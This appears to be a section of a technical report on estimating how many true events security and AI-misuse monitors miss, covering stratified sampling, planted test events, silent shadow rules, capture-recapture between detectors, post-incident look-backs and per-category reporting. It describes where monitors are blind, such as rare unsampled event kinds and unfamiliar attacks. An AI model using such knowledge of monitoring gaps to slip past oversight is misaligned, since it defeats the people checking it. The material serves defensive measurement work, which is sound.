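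Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide items into groups and use the model's score to set each item's chance of selection within its group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the mean squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from simple random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, choosing by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the groups improved it. On another set of digits, choosing by score alone worked best. The gains might be quite different for an alert filter, because the models in these tests misclassified between 0.44% and 19% of items, while only about 0.01% of suppressed alerts in the running example are true.

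### Kinds too rare to sample

Weights cannot correct for a kind of event that never appears in the sample. If the filter loses one case of file copying every 100 days, a 5% audit will find one about every five and a half years. Until it finds one, the estimated loss for that kind of event is zero, because there are no cases to weight.

Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of the 435 participants had the examination needed to confirm a diagnosis. The study reported 100% recall after correcting for verification bias, because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

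If the operator can name the rare kind in advance, staff can read those alerts separately. If the filter suppresses 20 file-copying alerts a day, they could read them all with about 4% of the effort of the 5% audit. This works only for kinds that someone has thought of and that raise an alert, so it doesn't help with an unfamiliar attack that looks like ordinary traffic.

### Planting known events

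An operator can also stage events of a known kind and count how many the monitoring team responds to. If staff stage 15 cases of file copying and the team responds to 12, recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%. This method works even when real events are too rare to sample. It also counts misses at every stage, including events that never raise an alert and alerts that a person wrongly closes.

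The result applies only to events like those the testers planted. Testers tend to use attacks they know, and the monitor's developers may have used the same ones to build it. A test account may also stand out in ways that a long-serving employee's account would not. Both problems would make recall look too high. Testers who use the hardest attacks they can devise would make it look too low. The operator should keep planted events out of the filter's training data, or the filter may learn to recognise the tests.

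Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, wanted to detect people who misuse CrowdStrike's security platform, for example by logging in with stolen credentials and switching off detections. Real cases were rare, so they planted events through a handful of exercises in which staff played the attackers on internal accounts. Their other examples came from existing alerts, investigators' tickets and cases that staff had found by hand.

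The new system's first stage could retain all the known cases while flagging 20% of events, or 40% of the known cases while flagging at most 2.5% of events. The known cases include some that the old rules missed, so they are a better test than only the cases the rules caught. But they exclude any kind of misuse that neither the rules nor the investigators ever found, so recall on all misuse could be lower.

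### Running the old rule silently

When an operator changes a rule, they can keep the old version running without sending its alerts to anyone. If raising a threshold cuts alerts from 1,000 a day to 300, the old version still records the 700 that staff no longer see, and staff can review a sample of those to estimate how many real incidents the change misses. The operator can test a new exclusion the same way by running a copy of the rule without it. The stored alerts then provide the evidence that staff would otherwise get from live alerts after the exclusion expired.

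CrowdStrike ran its new model alongside the old rules for five months. Investigators confirmed 23 true events among the 173 model alerts they reviewed (13%) and 71 among 1,925 rule alerts (4%). The rules' queue of high and critical alerts had missed 19 of the model's 23. Before switching off the rules, an operator would also need to know how many of the rules' 71 true events the model had missed.

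Running the old and new rules in parallel measures only what the new rule misses relative to the old one. If the old rule caught 60% of true events and the new one keeps 95% of those, the comparison shows a 5% loss, but the new rule may catch only 57% of all true events. Running a classifier silently also cannot show how people would have reacted to its decisions. For example, a user whose request it would have refused might have rephrased the request or given up.

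### Comparing two detectors

*Capture-recapture* can estimate how many events both detectors missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one detector finds *n*₁ true events, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The first detector's estimated recall is *m*/*n*₂, the share of the second detector's finds that the first also caught. In the running example, the monitor flags 540 of 600 true events over 30 days. Suppose these are all 500 easy events and 40 of the 100 hard ones, and that a second detector finds 60 events.

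| What the second detector finds | Overlap with the monitor | Estimated total | Estimated recall of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy, 10 hard (10% of each) | 54 | 600 | 90% |
| 55 easy, 5 hard | 57 | 568 | 95% |
| 30 easy, 30 hard | 42 | 771 | 70% |

Only the first estimate is correct. Recall looks too high when both detectors tend to catch the same events, and too low when the second specialises in events the first misses. The method works if the second detector is equally likely to catch every kind of event, even if the monitor is not. Real detectors seldom meet this condition, and two similar language models are especially unlikely to. A different type of source, such as reports from victims, may have less in common with the monitor, but it also misses some events. OpenAI found that its monitor had flagged every case employees reported. This is a capture-recapture estimate of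 100% recall, subject to the same bias.

The operator must also recognize when two finds are of the same event. If the operator misses a tenth of these matches, the overlap in the first row falls from 54 to about 49, and estimated recall falls from 90% to 81%.

### Looking back after an incident

Operators learn of some missed events later and can then check how the monitor handled them. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes how this works for card payments. Investigators check only a limited number of alerts. The bank learns about other frauds when customers report them, often days later, and some customers rarely read their statements.

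When a bank calculates recall from customer reports, the figure starts too high and falls as more reports arrive. Suppose the bank catches 900 of 1,000 frauds. Customers report 40 of the other 100 within a week and another 30 within three months, and never notice the rest. The bank would calculate a recall of 96% after a week and 93% after three months, and its estimate would never fall to the true 90%.

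If a bank blocks a transaction or an account, it lacks labels for the cases it blocked. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a bank that refuses to open a suspicious account never learns whether the applicant would have committed fraud. The paper assumes that the truth about accepted applicants eventually emerges. That may be reasonable for accounts that run up unpaid debts, but it is much less so for money laundering or AI misuse, where there may not be a customer who notices a loss.

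Look-backs work well for explaining how a known event got past the monitor, if the operator kept the records. They give poor estimates of recall because the events that are discovered tend to be large or to have victims who complain. Look-backs also benefit from hindsight, as OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack did.

### What an operator should report

None of these methods gives an unbiased figure for every kind of event, so a report should give the source of each figure. It should also give recall separately for each kind of event, with an interval. For example, a monitor might catch 282 of 300 planted password-guessing events, or 94% (91% to 96%), and 12 of 15 planted file-copying events, or 80% (52% to 96%). The overall recall of 93% would not show managers that they need more file-copying tests before relying on that result.

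A report also needs to show how many alerts each kind of suppression removed and which of those alerts someone has checked. The table continues the running example over 30 days and adds an exclusion for a backup server.

| Operation | Alerts suppressed | Read in audit | True alerts found | True alerts lost (95% interval) | Last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 285,000 | 14,250 | 1 | 1 to about 110 | This month |
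| Daily limit of 500 | 510 | 255 | 8 | 10 to 27 | This month |
| Backup server exclusion | 6,000 | 0 | Not checked | Unknown | 14 months ago |

The table must show how many alerts staff read beside how many true alerts they found, because finding none means little if they read ten and nothing if they read none. If the table recorded only true alerts found, the exclusion in the last row would look harmless. The operator should probably sample that exclusion next.

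The review date matters because a measurement applies to the system and traffic at the time. A new model, a changed threshold or a different kind of attacker can make last year's recall figure irrelevant. Operators should repeat the audit after any substantial change as well as on a schedule, and keep earlier results so they can see a gradual decline.

Publishing all of this would help attackers, who could look for the kinds of event with the lowest recall. Drew and colleagues withheld some details of their system for a similar reason. An operator can instead give the full figures to its board, its regulator or an outside auditor, and publish how often it samples and who checks the results.
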